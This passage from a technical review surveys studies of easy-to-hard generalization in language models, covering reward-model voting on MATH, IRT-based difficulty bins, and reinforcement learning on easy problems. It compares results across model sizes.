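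All three kinds of reward model started from Llemma. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether a whole solution ends in the right answer. It trains on 32 sampled solutions per question, each marked right or wrong by its final answer. A process reward model learns to predict whether each step is right. People labeled the steps by hand for PRM800K, and an automatic method called Math-Shepherd labeled them for MetaMath. The combined model (OPRM) trains on both kinds of data.

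In a test with equal numbers of right and wrong examples, the 7B outcome model classified 64.3% of steps and 71.7% of final outcomes correctly. The process model scored 80.4% and 63.5%, and the combined model 79.8% and 74.4%. With human step labels, the combined model also gave the best results in use. With Math-Shepherd's labels, adding outcome data made no significant difference, perhaps because those automatic labels already come from final answers.

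To use a reward model, the researchers sampled up to 1,024 solutions to each problem. Majority voting, which needs no reward model, picks the most common answer. Weighted voting adds up the reward model's scores for each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. In one level 5 problem, a robot that takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre crosses a hallway in 90 seconds, and the solver must find the hallway's length. The most common answer was 36 metres, with 139 votes from solutions that mixed up hours and seconds. The correct answer, 10 metres, had 99 votes. The combined model gave the solutions with the unit error very low scores, so 10 metres won the weighted vote by 23.7 to 11.3.

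This example suggests why judging might carry over from easy problems to hard ones better than solving does. A unit error is the same in both, and a judge that looks at one step at a time doesn't have to work out how to reach the answer. The reward models carried over best in algebra and precalculus and worst in counting and probability.

The figures in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* also include results for a small judge paired with a large generator and a large judge paired with a small generator. The table gives accuracy on all 500 problems for models trained on easy PRM800K data, with 1,024 samples per problem.

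| Generator | Majority voting | Weighted voting, 7B reward model | Weighted voting, 34B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 37.1 | 42.7 | 46.3 |
| 34B | 46.5 | 50.7 | 52.5 |

With a 34B reward model, the 7B generator matched the 34B generator with plain voting, probably because the 7B generator often produces a correct solution that the reward model can identify. The 34B generator is much more likely than the 7B to solve a problem in a single attempt, but when each makes 1,024 attempts, the share of problems with at least one correct solution is much closer.

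A 7B reward model improved the 34B generator by 4.2 points, less than the 5.6 points it added to a generator of its own size. The setup resembles weak-to-strong supervision, except that the smaller model scores solutions instead of labeling. But the gain depended on using the scores to weight a vote. When the researchers instead took the single highest-scoring solution, a method called best-of-*n*, the 7B reward model lowered the 34B generator to 43.0%, below plain voting. Best-of-*n* clearly beat plain voting only when the reward model was larger than the generator. The researchers suspect that among so many samples, a weak reward model will give some wrong solution a very high score. Weighted voting is less vulnerable to this because one such solution can't outweigh hundreds of others.

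The researchers conclude that evaluators generalize from easy to hard better than generators do, partly because weighted voting helped more on harder problems. This is true in relative terms. With a 34B reward model, the 7B generator's accuracy rose from 19.2% to about 28% on levels 4 and 5, a relative gain of nearly half, and from 56.8% to 66.5% on levels 1 to 3, a relative gain of about a sixth. In percentage points, however, the gain was no larger on the hard levels (9) than on the easy ones (10). The 34B generator with a 7B reward model also gained about four points on each. These are still good results for reward models that never trained on a hard problem. But because every model in these figures had only easy training, there is no hard-trained reward model to compare with, and the figures can't be used to calculate a recovered share for reward models at either size.

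### Reinforcement learning at 7 billion parameters

The researchers also used their reward models for reinforcement learning, but only at 7B. The results therefore can't show the effect of model size, though they do help test whether full training is really an upper limit on performance. The table gives accuracy on levels 4 and 5 under greedy decoding. All the reinforcement-learning runs in it used PPO, a standard method, and started from the model with SFT on easy levels.

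| Training of Llemma-7B | PRM800K | MetaMath |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on easy levels | 12.2 | 14.9 |
| SFT on all levels | 9.9 | 13.7 |
| PPO on easy problems with known answers | 14.1 | 15.3 |
| PPO on all problems, with an easy-trained reward model scoring the solutions | 14.9 | 16.0 |
| PPO on all problems with known answers | 10.7 | 13.4 |

In both columns, the models that never saw an answer to a hard problem did best. With PRM800K, PPO on hard problems alone, with known answers, did even worse, at 9.2%. This is plausibly because a 7B model rarely solves a hard problem, so it gets little reward to learn from, and because some of its correct answers come from faulty reasoning, which the reward then reinforces.

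Some of these differences are tiny. With MetaMath, easy SFT beat full SFT by three problems (14.9% against 13.7%). PPO with the reward model beat PPO with all the answers by seven problems with MetaMath and eleven with PRM800K. The researchers also chose when to stop training by accuracy on the validation set, 500 problems drawn at random from MATH's test problems. That set presumably includes hard problems, so a few answers to hard problems may have influenced the results after all.

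In the paper's main result, the 7B model scored 34.0% on the whole test with human supervision on easy problems only. An earlier model trained on every level scored 33.0%. The best models solved 26 more problems than models trained with SFT on easy MetaMath problems, and 23 of the 26 were from the easy levels, 1 to 3. Later studies of reinforcement learning on easy problems use newer models and more than one size.

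### Code Llama on programming problems

The researchers repeated part of the study on APPS, a set of programming problems grouped as introductory, interview and competition. They trained Code Llama 7B and 34B on either introductory problems or all three groups, then tested the models on 100 introductory, 300 interview and 100 competition problems. The scores below are average accuracy with greedy decoding, where accuracy is the share of a problem's automatic checks that the program passes.

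| Test problems | Size | Trained on all | Easy-trained | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 7B | 31.4 | 26.8 | 4.6 |
| Introductory | 34B | 37.6 | 33.9 | 3.7 |
| Interview | 7B | 15.5 | 14.1 | 1.4 |
| Interview | 34B | 19.9 | 19.4 | 0.5 |
| Competition | 7B | 12.2 | 9.5 | 2.7 |
| Competition | 34B | 11.3 | 8.5 | 2.8 |

The gap narrows slightly with model size on interview problems and stays the same on competition problems. The paper has no score for untrained Code Llama on APPS, so the share of the gain recovered by training on easy problems is unknown.

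These results give little evidence of a trend with model size. The 34B model scored lower than the 7B model on competition problems after either kind of training, probably because a test of 100 problems is noisy. Under strict accuracy, which counts a program only if it passes every check, training on easy problems gave slightly better results on interview problems at both sizes than training on hard ones (3.0% against 2.3% at 7B, and 6.0% against 5.0% at 34B). Neither model solved more than two of the 100 competition problems after either kind of training. The largest loss from easy training was on the easy problems themselves, as in MATH, and more training data would again explain it.

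Using an outcome reward model trained on introductory problems to pick the best of 16 sampled programs, instead of sampling just one, raised strict accuracy on interview problems from 2.7% to 5.0% at 7B and from 3.3% to 10.7% at 34B. Most of the difference between the sizes comes from the generators, because the 34B model produced at least one fully correct program for 18.3% of the interview problems and the 7B model for only 9.3%. When the 16 samples included a correct program, the reward model picked one about 54% of the time at 7B and 58% at 34B.

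## Models of 1 to 14 billion parameters across ten difficulty levels

The Llama-2 and Llemma comparisons each used one easy set and one hard set per model size. Yeganeh Kordi, Nihal Nayak and colleagues used ten levels of difficulty in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, released in November 2025 and presented at the EACL conference in March 2026. They sorted the questions of six public datasets into these levels, fine-tuned seven models on one level at a time, and tested each trained model on the other nine.

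At every model size tested, from 1 to 14 billion parameters, training on easy questions helped little on the hardest ones and sometimes made performance on them worse. This appears to contradict what Hase and colleagues found with Llama-2, but whether it does depends on how each study defines hard questions and what it compares the easy-trained model with.

### How thousands of models rated the questions

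Item response theory (IRT), the method behind the ten levels, treats every answer as a contest between the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of the question. Kordi and colleagues used its simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. When the two are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. It rises to 73% if ability is one unit higher and 88% if ability is two units higher, and falls to 27% if ability is one unit lower. Fitting the model means finding the abilities and difficulties that make the observed right and wrong answers most probable.

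The difficulty scores are based on answers from thousands of language models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on the Hugging Face site that keeps each model's answer to each question. They don't use human judgments of difficulty. If every model has answered every question, the Rasch model ranks the questions in the same order as the share of models that got them right. The ten levels, which the researchers call bins and number from 0 (easiest) to 9 (hardest), are then roughly what you would get by sorting each dataset by how often models fail and dividing it into tenths.

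Other versions of IRT add parameters for how sharply a question separates strong test-takers from weak ones, for lucky guesses, and for questions that even the best test-takers often miss. The researchers tried these versions and rejected them because different parameters could explain the same failures. The four-parameter version placed questions that no model had answered correctly in the middle of the scale, in bins 4 and 5.

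Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, had already rated questions from the same leaderboard, where they had access to results for more than 5,000 models. They covered GSM8K, ARC and Winogrande, a set of commonsense questions. They kept a term for guessing:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

where *c* is the chance of getting the question right without knowing anything, about 0.25 for a question with four options. Kordi and colleagues found that a guessing term made some easy questions look guessable, which gave them artificially high difficulty scores. Ding and colleagues found that the one-parameter model worked best on their data, both with the guessing term and without it.

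The Rasch scores passed two checks. Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters, whose answers were not used to compute the scores, also did worse on the harder bins. The researchers then read samples from the hardest bins, because a wrong answer key makes a question look harder than it is. They found no systematic mislabeling, though five questions in GSM8K's hardest bin, less than 4% of it, had wrong keys.

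### Questions that are hard for models and easy for people

The model-based scores correlate only weakly with the human measures that Hase and colleagues mostly used. Kordi and colleagues compared the two with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the questions in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Most correlations were below 0.3, and the highest were 0.56 for answer length in MATH and 0.49 for the number of solution steps in GSM8K. Even these two relationships didn't hold in other datasets. The number of steps in MATH had a correlation of −0.08, and in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, questions with longer answers tended to be slightly easier (−0.28). School levels and expert ratings were almost unrelated to the model-based scores.

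The paper gives examples of questions on which the two measures disagree.

| Question | Human label | Bin (0 easiest, 9 hardest) |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to a rolling ball if a force pushes it the way it is already moving? | Third grade | 9 |
| How many people must a pollster ask for a 2.5% margin of error? | High school | 9 |
| What is a possible negative effect of a dam? | Eighth grade | 0 |
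| What kind of enzyme moves a nitrogen group from one reactant to another? | College | 0 |

Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B answered the questions about the dam and the enzyme correctly but got the ones about the ball and the poll wrong. Some of the difficulty is unrelated to the subject. The standard formula for the poll gives 1,536.6 people, and the answer options include both 1,536 and 1,537, so a model that knows the statistics can still get the question wrong by rounding down. A question on an advanced subject can also be easy. A GPQA question about a coating technique called High Power Impulse Magnetron Sputtering is labeled postgraduate but is in bin 0, and only one of its options mentions pulses.

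People and models agree more about difficulty when people compare questions directly. Ding and colleagues showed 50 participants pairs of questions and asked which was harder, with five people judging each pair. The majority judgment matched the model-based ranking on 94% of GSM8K pairs, 74% of ARC pairs and 73% of Winogrande pairs, where chance would give 50%. A 74% match on randomly chosen pairs would correspond to a Kendall rank correlation of about 0.5, far higher than school grades achieve on ARC. These percentages are rough because each dataset had only 100 pairs, and many participants reported trouble ranking the ARC and Winogrande pairs. Still, part of the disagreement between human and model difficulty probably comes from labels such as school grade, which poorly reflect what people find hard.

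### Training on one level at a time

The six datasets are ARC, GSM8K, MMLU-Pro, MATH, BBH and MuSR. BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) consists of reasoning tasks on which earlier models did poorly, and MuSR consists of questions about long stories, such as who committed a murder. From MATH, the researchers took only level 5 problems, as the leaderboard does, so even the easiest MATH bin contains only problems that Sun and colleagues counted as hard in the Llemma study. The researchers also tried two smaller datasets, but these had fewer than 55 questions per bin and showed no consistent pattern.

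The seven models are Llama 3.2 at 1 and 3 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 at 8 billion, and Qwen2.5 at 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion. All are instruction-tuned, meaning their developers had already trained them to answer questions and follow requests. Hase and colleagues used the plain pretrained Llama-2 for their size comparison.

For each dataset, Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on each bin, adjusting all of its weights over five passes through the questions. This took 60 training runs per model and 420 in all. They then measured accuracy on the other nine bins and subtracted the original model's zero-shot accuracy on the same bin. The results form a grid for each model and dataset, with the training bins as rows and the test bins as columns. The diagonal is blank because those cells would test a model on its own training questions.

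An ARC bin has about 117 training questions, and each model received roughly 75 weight updates of eight questions each. The test sets were the same size, so a single question moves an ARC score by almost a percentage point, and a score near 90% has a standard error of about three points. The researchers fixed every random seed at one value, whereas Hase and colleagues repeated their runs with five draws of training data. No single cell of a grid is therefore reliable, and the evidence comes from patterns across many cells and several datasets.

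Training on the MATH dataset's own solutions lowered every model's accuracy well below its zero-shot score, so the researchers replaced them with correct solutions written by Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. They sampled 16 solutions per problem and then 32 more with the correct final answer in the worked examples of the prompt. If no sample was correct, the original solution presumably stayed in the training set. Such problems would mostly be in the hard bins, so those bins may contain more of the original solutions that lowered accuracy. The drop in accuracy also shows that fine-tuning can push an instruction-tuned model below its zero-shot score because of how the solutions are written, whatever their difficulty.

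### Gains close to the training level and losses far from it

The largest improvements are next to the diagonal, where the training and test questions have similar difficulty. The improvements shrink as the difference in difficulty grows, and when it is large, the trained model often does worse than the untrained one. This happens both from easy to hard and from hard to easy.

The decline is clearest on MMLU-Pro, where Qwen2.5 14B trained on bin 0 does well on the neighboring easy bins but quickly loses its advantage from bin 5 upward. On BBH, training on the hardest bins lowers accuracy on the easy ones throughout. On ARC, there are almost no gains or losses anywhere, as one would expect if 75 small updates barely changed a model that could already answer grade-school science questions.

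GSM8K is the main exception. The Qwen models trained on one level improved moderately on others, including distant ones, while the Llama models didn't improve on most levels. The evaluation cut off every answer after 256 tokens, which may have contributed to Qwen's gains. Instruction-tuned models tend to write long solutions to word problems, but the solutions in GSM8K are short, so training on any level could have raised accuracy at all levels by teaching the model to finish in time. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama models had the same limit and didn't benefit.

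Part of the loss at long distances may come from how IRT selects questions. A question ends up in bin 9 because models of many kinds fail it, often because a wrong answer looks right, as with 1,536 in the polling question. A model trained on bin 0 sees only questions whose obvious answer is correct, while one trained on bin 9 sees many whose obvious answer is wrong and may start to avoid the right answer on easy questions. If so, this part of the loss comes from training on a narrow selection of questions, and a more varied set with the same average difficulty would do less damage. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* leaves mixtures of bins to future work.

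The hard-to-easy half of each grid also has a ceiling effect. Questions were put in bin 0 because most models already answer them correctly, so training on hard questions can easily lower the score there but hardly raise it. The easy-to-hard half has more room for improvement, so weak results there are more informative.

### Seven model sizes

Kordi and colleagues show a set of grids for each of the seven models and find the same pattern in all of them. The larger models are more accurate, but they too gain little over their zero-shot scores when the training and test levels are far apart. The researchers attribute the pattern to how the training data are distributed across difficulty levels, and much less to model capacity.

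The comparison by size is less exact than the rest of the study because it relies on the visual similarity of the colored grids, without a statistic such as each model's average gain at each distance. Each cell carries several points of noise, so it would be hard to see a moderate trend, such as a loss of four points at 1.5 billion parameters that shrinks to two points at 14 billion. The grids do rule out a dramatic change. If easy training had failed at 1 billion parameters and worked fully at 14 billion, the pattern near the diagonal would have spread across the whole upper half of the grid.

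Model family mattered more than size on at least one dataset, GSM8K. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B have about the same number of parameters, but the Qwen models generalized from one difficulty level to others and the Llama models mostly didn't. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 differ in their pretraining text and instruction tuning. Either difference could matter, and its effect can be confused with that of scale when a comparison of sizes mixes families. The four Qwen models are therefore a cleaner test of size. The largest has about nine times as many parameters as the smallest, close to the factor of ten between the smallest and largest Llama-2 models.

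How far the pattern extends beyond 14 billion parameters is a guess. According to the November 2025 version of the paper, the consistency suggests the findings will hold "even with larger model sizes". Another version has the narrower phrase "across different model sizes", which fits the evidence better because none of the models was in the 70-billion-parameter class where Hase and colleagues got most of their results.

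*Easy2Hard-Bench* reports an earlier experiment with a similar design and two very different models. Ding and colleagues split the training questions into seven bins by difficulty, then fine-tuned a model on each bin and another on a random mixture of the same size. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a large commercial model from OpenAI, on GSM8K and on problems from US mathematics competitions. For chess puzzles, they used GPT-2, a much smaller and older model that other developers had retrained on records of chess games.

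Here too, the best results formed a ridge along the diagonal, where training and test difficulty match. The ridge extended further across difficulties for the small chess model than for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ding and colleagues suggest that, on complex real-world tasks, large language models trained with SFT have trouble generalizing from easy to hard problems, and they connect this to the poor scaling that Burns and colleagues reported.

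GPT-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo differed in task and pretraining as well as size, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of size. GPT-2 had a chess-only vocabulary, had learned from a vast number of chess games and was tested on chess, while GPT-3.5 Turbo is a general model and was tested on mathematics. The experiment does show that the ridge appears when a model is trained and tested on separate questions, and when the baseline is a model trained on mixed difficulties. The pattern that Kordi and colleagues found is therefore unlikely to be a product of their blank diagonal or their zero-shot baseline.

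### How far this contradicts the Llama-2 result

Kordi and colleagues present their findings as a direct challenge to Hase and colleagues and to Sun and colleagues, who they think may have overestimated easy-to-hard generalization. But the studies report different quantities. Each cell of a grid gives only the numerator of the SGR formula, the gain from easy training. Measuring the denominator, the gain from hard training, would require training a model on some of the questions in a bin and testing it on the rest, and the researchers left that cell blank.

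The recovered share (SGR) also depends on how much a model would gain from training on hard questions. Suppose training on bin 0 raises a model's accuracy on bin 9 by one point. The SGR is 0.2 if training on other bin 9 questions would have raised it by five points, and 1 if the gain would have been one point. Two models with identical grids could therefore have very different SGRs, so the SGR could rise, fall or stay flat with size even if the grids look the same from 1 to 14 billion parameters.

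The model trained on bin 8 is the nearest substitute for the ceiling on bin 9. Since gains tend to be largest when the training and test bins are close, this model should usually beat its zero-shot score on bin 9, while the model trained on bin 0 is often below its own. The recovered share would then be negative. Hase and colleagues reported no such result in their main comparisons, so the two studies disagree when the training and test bins are furthest apart. On ARC the substitute doesn't help, because neither model differs much from the untrained one and the ratio would be close to zero divided by zero.

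Kordi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how the earlier studies sorted their questions. If human labels hardly track which questions are difficult for models, then the human "easy" and "hard" sets contain much the same mixture of difficulty for a model, and training on one would work about as well as training on the other. They add that two or three broad groups only allow comparisons between neighboring difficulty levels, while ten bins also allow comparisons between levels that are far apart. They also argue that results from six datasets are less likely to reflect the quirks of one.

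Hase and colleagues' own results mostly support this reply. Their largest absolute gap appeared when they sorted questions by difficulty for small models rather than by a human measure, and Llama-2-70B scored only a little lower on their college questions than on their high school ones. The flat SGR from 7 to 70 billion parameters may therefore reflect training and test sets that would fall in the same or neighboring bins of the ten, where Kordi and colleagues also find that training helps. Kordi's group cites the weaker results that Hase and colleagues got when training and test questions were further apart in difficulty as consistent with its own.

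Overlapping labels don't explain everything, though. Human and model difficulty agree best on GSM8K, with a correlation of 0.49 for solution steps and a 94% match in the pairwise survey. If overlapping labels were the full explanation, easy training should have looked worst on GSM8K in both the earlier and the new work. Hase and colleagues did find a larger gap on GSM8K than on the science questions, but easy examples in a prompt still recovered most of the gain. GSM8K is also the only dataset where Kordi and colleagues report moderate generalization, at least for Qwen.

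The training methods also differ. Fine-tuning all the weights on about 117 questions of nearly uniform difficulty can erase things the model knew, which ten examples in a prompt can hardly do. An instruction-tuned model has more to lose because its developers have already trained it for this kind of task. High zero-shot accuracy also leaves less room for any training to help. Some of the drops below zero-shot accuracy may therefore reflect damage from narrow fine-tuning. That damage would affect a deployed system fine-tuned this way, but it reveals little about whether easy examples can draw out an ability the model already has. Running the same seven models with examples from each difficulty bin in the prompt would separate the damage from a failure of easy examples to draw out that ability.

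People can easily label some questions that models find hard, such as what happens to a rolling ball when something pushes it from behind. Developers can collect more of these questions and train on them, however badly models do at first. Easy-to-hard generalization is needed for questions that people can't label reliably, so human difficulty is the relevant measure there, even though it predicts model failures poorly. The most useful experiment would train models on questions that are easy on both measures and test them on questions that are hard on both. Neither study did this, but the leaderboard scores and human labels for ARC, MMLU-Pro and GSM8K already exist, so selecting the questions would take little work.

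## Reinforcement learning on easy problems in small and mid-sized models

In supervised fine-tuning, every training problem comes with a worked solution, so even a small model has something to imitate on a hard problem. In reinforcement learning, the model has to find the solution itself, and the training signal depends on whether its answer was right. It therefore doesn't learn how to solve a problem that it never gets right. A small model trained on hard problems may get almost no reward, and it can score lower than the same model trained on easy problems, even though the hard-trained score is supposed to be the ceiling.

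The experiments below all use GRPO or a close relative. For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts, often eight, and a checker scores each one as 1 or 0. Each attempt then gets an advantage, which is its score minus the group's average. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. If all eight attempts fail, the average is 0, every advantage is 0, and the problem has no effect on the model. The same happens if all eight succeed. For a model that solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance of a mixed group is

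1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸

This is about 8% when *p* is 1%, 83% when *p* is 20%, and 99% when *p* is 50%. It falls to 8% again when *p* is 99%, so a problem can also be too easy to learn from. Many researchers add a small reward for writing the answer in the required format, so a model that always fails can still learn the format.

### Small models trained directly on the hardest problems

Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, measured all three scores that SGR requires. They trained three instruction-tuned models on MATH levels 1 to 4 in equal shares, on level 4 alone, or on level 5 alone, using 12,800 training samples each time. The table gives accuracy on level 5, and its last column gives the SGR calculated from the runs on levels 1 to 4 and on level 5.

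| Model | Untrained | Levels 1 to 4 | Level 4 only | Level 5 only | Absolute gap | SGR formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8.2 | 25.7 | 20.6 | 3.7 | −22.0 | −3.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.6 | 10.2 | 0.3 | 7.6 | −2.6 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 20.0 | 36.8 | 36.0 | 36.8 | 0.0 | 1.00 |

Training the 1.5B model on level 5 cut its accuracy on level 5 by more than half, while training on the easier levels tripled it. Its SGR is negative because the ceiling (accuracy after training on level 5) is below the floor (accuracy before training). Both kinds of training made Llama worse, so its SGR of 0.57 is misleadingly high. Only the SGR of 1.00 for Qwen2.5 3B can be interpreted as intended.

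The absolute gap is easier to interpret. Between the two Qwen models it goes from −22 points to 0. Hard training caught up, presumably because the 3B model solved enough level 5 problems to learn from them, and easy training didn't get worse as the model grew. Parashar and colleagues conclude that models largely cannot learn directly from difficult examples, citing the 1.5B result as an example. The 3B Qwen result in their appendix doesn't support that conclusion for MATH.

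Sparse reward explains why the 1.5B model gained nothing from training on level 5, but not why it lost accuracy. Parashar and colleagues gave partial reward for correct formatting, so a model that seldom found the right answer learned mostly about format. They also warn that training on one narrow set of problems can lead to memorization. The 1.5B model's accuracy also fell on level 2, from 27.9% to 21.1%.

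The easiest problems also helped larger models less. The 1.5B model scored 20.6% on level 5 after training on level 4 alone, 21.5% with levels 3 and 2 added, and 25.7% with level 1 added as well. For Qwen2.5 3B, adding all three lower levels raised the score by less than a point. The researchers' method, which starts with mostly easy problems and gradually shifts to harder ones, beat the equal mixture by 2.9 points at 1.5B and 1.3 points at 3B.

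But the step from level 4 to level 5 is short, and the Llemma study counted level 4 as hard. Two puzzle tasks test whether the pattern holds elsewhere. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Training problems had two to five numbers, and test problems had six. At 1.5B, easy training reached 9.2% and hard training 5.3%, from a floor of 0.1%, for an SGR of about 1.75. At 3B, Qwen reached 9.4% with easy training and 8.5% with hard training, for an SGR of 1.11. But another table in the same paper lists 7.8% for what should be the same easy-trained 3B model, which would make the SGR 0.92. The 9.4% matches the row for a different training schedule, so one of the two figures is probably a copying error. With either figure, the advantage of easy training is smaller at 3B than at 1.5B.

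In Blocksworld, the model plans how to move blocks into a target arrangement. The test required eight-step plans, and all three models scored zero after training on plans of that length. The floor was also zero, so SGR is undefined. After training on plans of one to six steps, Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 2.6% and Qwen2.5 3B scored 14.6%, so the advantage of easy training grew with model size here.

The 3B model did better than in either of these runs when it trained only on six-step plans. It then solved 48.3% of the eight-step problems, about twice the score of the best mixed schedule. The 1.5B model scored zero after the same training. Before training, Qwen2.5 3B solved 1% of the six-step problems and the 1.5B model solved none, so a few early successes may have been enough for the larger model to start learning. But Llama 3.2 3B also started at 1% and did not improve, so luck in the first few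 hundred training steps may also matter.

### When a model is rewarded for lucky guesses

A model can also fail on hard problems while getting plenty of reward. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, proved this for a simplified one-layer model. The input lists the links of two separate chains of *n* points each, followed by a starting point on one of them. The model has to name the last point of that chain. It moves one point at a time and stops at the end of either chain. It gets a reward of 1 if it stops at the right end and 0 otherwise.

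Before training, the model slightly prefers to step forward, but it sometimes steps backward or makes a stray jump to a distant point. After a stray jump, it is equally likely to finish at either end. If *h* is the probability of at least one stray jump and *S* is the probability of success without any, then

P(correct) = (1 − *h*) × *S* + *h*/2

Suppose each step has a 20% chance of being a stray jump. A model starting five steps from the end has a 33% chance of getting there without one, so success is real evidence that its steps were good. A model starting 50 steps away has a chance of about one in 70,000. In that case it succeeds half the time regardless of how good its steps were, so the reward gives almost no information about which steps to repeat.

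The theorems show that if a fixed share *c* of the training problems start within a fixed number of steps of the end, the model learns to step forward with probability at least 1 − ε in training time proportional to *n*²/(*c*ε²). It can then follow chains from any starting point, including points further from the end than those it trained on. If every training problem starts at least a fixed fraction of *n* away from the end, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with *n*. The proofs assume a linear model and exact gradients, among other simplifications, but the same behaviour appeared in small experiments that dropped most of these assumptions.

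They also tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using systems of equations in which each variable is 0 or 1 and depends on up to two others. A problem's complexity is the length of the longest chain of dependencies leading to the variable in the question. All tests used problems of complexity 15.

| Complexity of the training problems | Accuracy at complexity 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9 |
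| 1 to 15 | 96.2 |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6 |

The hard-trained run's 52.9% is close to guessing, since there are only two possible answers. By the formula for mixed groups, a model that guesses gets both right and wrong attempts in 99% of its groups of eight, so nonzero advantages were common, but they didn't favour good reasoning over bad. The model trained on complexity 1 to 10 never saw a problem as hard as those in the test and still solved more than 90% of them. SGR is useless here because the hard-trained run barely improved on chance. The absolute gap is −38.7 points.

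Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct showed the same pattern, as did a 100-million-parameter model that the researchers had pretrained on simpler problems of a similar kind. The smaller model solved 43% of the hardest problems after training on those alone, 85% after training on a mixture, and 79% after training on a mixture without the hardest ones. A problem counted as solved if any of 128 attempts was right. Because of this measure and the different task, these percentages can't be compared with the 3B figures to find an effect of model size.

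### How far training on easy problems reaches

The theory allows for training on simple problems alone, and this worked for the one-layer model, which trained on problems of at most four steps and then solved every test problem of up to eleven. Ran-Milo and colleagues report that the 3B language model, however, did not generalize to the hardest problems when trained only on very simple ones. They leave open what minimum mixture is needed. Some training problems probably have to be hard enough to require the same reasoning as the test.

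*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows the limits of such gains in more detail. OMEGA is a set of 40 programs that generate mathematics problems at graded levels of complexity. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems from levels 1 and 2 of a problem type, then tested it on new problems from those levels and on harder ones. In Zebra Logic, a type of deduction puzzle, the model started at 30% and gained 61 points on the training levels and 53 points on harder problems. In geometry, it started below 15% and gained 31 and 8 points, respectively.

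The gains at level 3 mostly did not extend to harder levels. On problems asking for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, training on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy at level 3 from 6% to 10%, but accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3%. It also stayed at 3% when the researchers trained on levels 1 to 4, so the distance between training and test levels can't be the whole explanation. A model that solves only 3% of level 5 problems may not improve on them however much it practices on smaller numbers.

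OMEGA has no run trained only on level 5, so SGR can't be calculated. The study also covers just one model size. Its second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, has as many parameters as the first and showed the same patterns.

In the problems above, "harder" means more steps or larger numbers. OMEGA also includes problems that are hard because the usual method fails. For example, a model can learn to solve cubic equations by trying simple fractions as roots, but that doesn't work for *x*⁵ + 10*x*³ + 20*x* = 4, which requires a substitution that turns it into a quadratic equation. After models trained on problems that the usual method solves, their accuracy on problems that need a new method stayed near zero in most settings. Models that had learned two skills separately also usually failed on problems that required combining them. Scientific questions whose answers nobody knows may be hard in these ways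 too, so success on slightly harder problems of a single type is weak evidence that a model could answer them.

### Easy labels combined with unlabeled hard problems

Developers usually have hard problems even when they lack the answers. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents EasyRL, a method that uses easy problems with answers and hard problems without them. The researchers took 20,000 competition-style problems, rated for difficulty from 1 to 10. They kept the answers to 2,000 problems rated 3.0 to 4.5 and withheld the answers to the other 18,000, which were rated 5.0 to 10.0.

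First, the model trains with GRPO on the 2,000 easy problems. It then answers each hard problem twice. If the two answers agree, EasyRL uses that answer as the label. If they differ, the model reviews them, and EasyRL keeps the result only when the uncertainty is low enough. The model trains on these newly labeled problems along with the original easy ones, then tries the remaining problems again, for three rounds in all. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

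| Model | Untrained | GRPO on easy labels only | EasyRL | Gain from EasyRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.6 | 35.7 | 40.3 | 7.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 21.4 | 23.6 | 24.9 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 38.5 | 43.3 | 50.6 | 12.1 |

Within the Qwen family, both methods gained more at 7B than at 1.5B. The Llama model is between them in size but gained the least, as in several of the comparisons above, so model family again matters at least as much as parameter count. Part of EasyRL's advantage comes from the model's attempts at hard problems, and the larger model did better on these. By the third round, the problems the 7B model labeled for itself had an average difficulty of 7.4, compared with 7.0 for the 1.5B model.

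The study has no run trained on hard labels alone, so a true SGR can't be calculated. A run with correct labels for all 20,000 easy and hard problems scored 39.5 at 1.5B and 49.5 at 7B. With that run as the ceiling, GRPO on easy labels recovered 0.45 of the possible gain at 1.5B and 0.44 at 7B. The recovered share barely changed, although the absolute gap grew from 3.8 to 6.2 points. These shares are rough because the five benchmarks mix easy and hard problems, and because the ceiling run had ten times as many labeled problems, which would probably have helped whatever their difficulty. EasyRL slightly exceeded the ceiling at both sizes.

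The averages are also noisy because two of the five benchmarks, the AIME and AMC contests, have only 30 and 40 problems but count as much as the others. At 7B, three more correct answers on AIME and four more on AMC account for 4 of the 12.1 points. On OlympiadBench, a larger set of olympiad problems, EasyRL gained 3.0 points at 1.5B and 7.4 at 7B, so the direction of the trend doesn't depend on the small tests.

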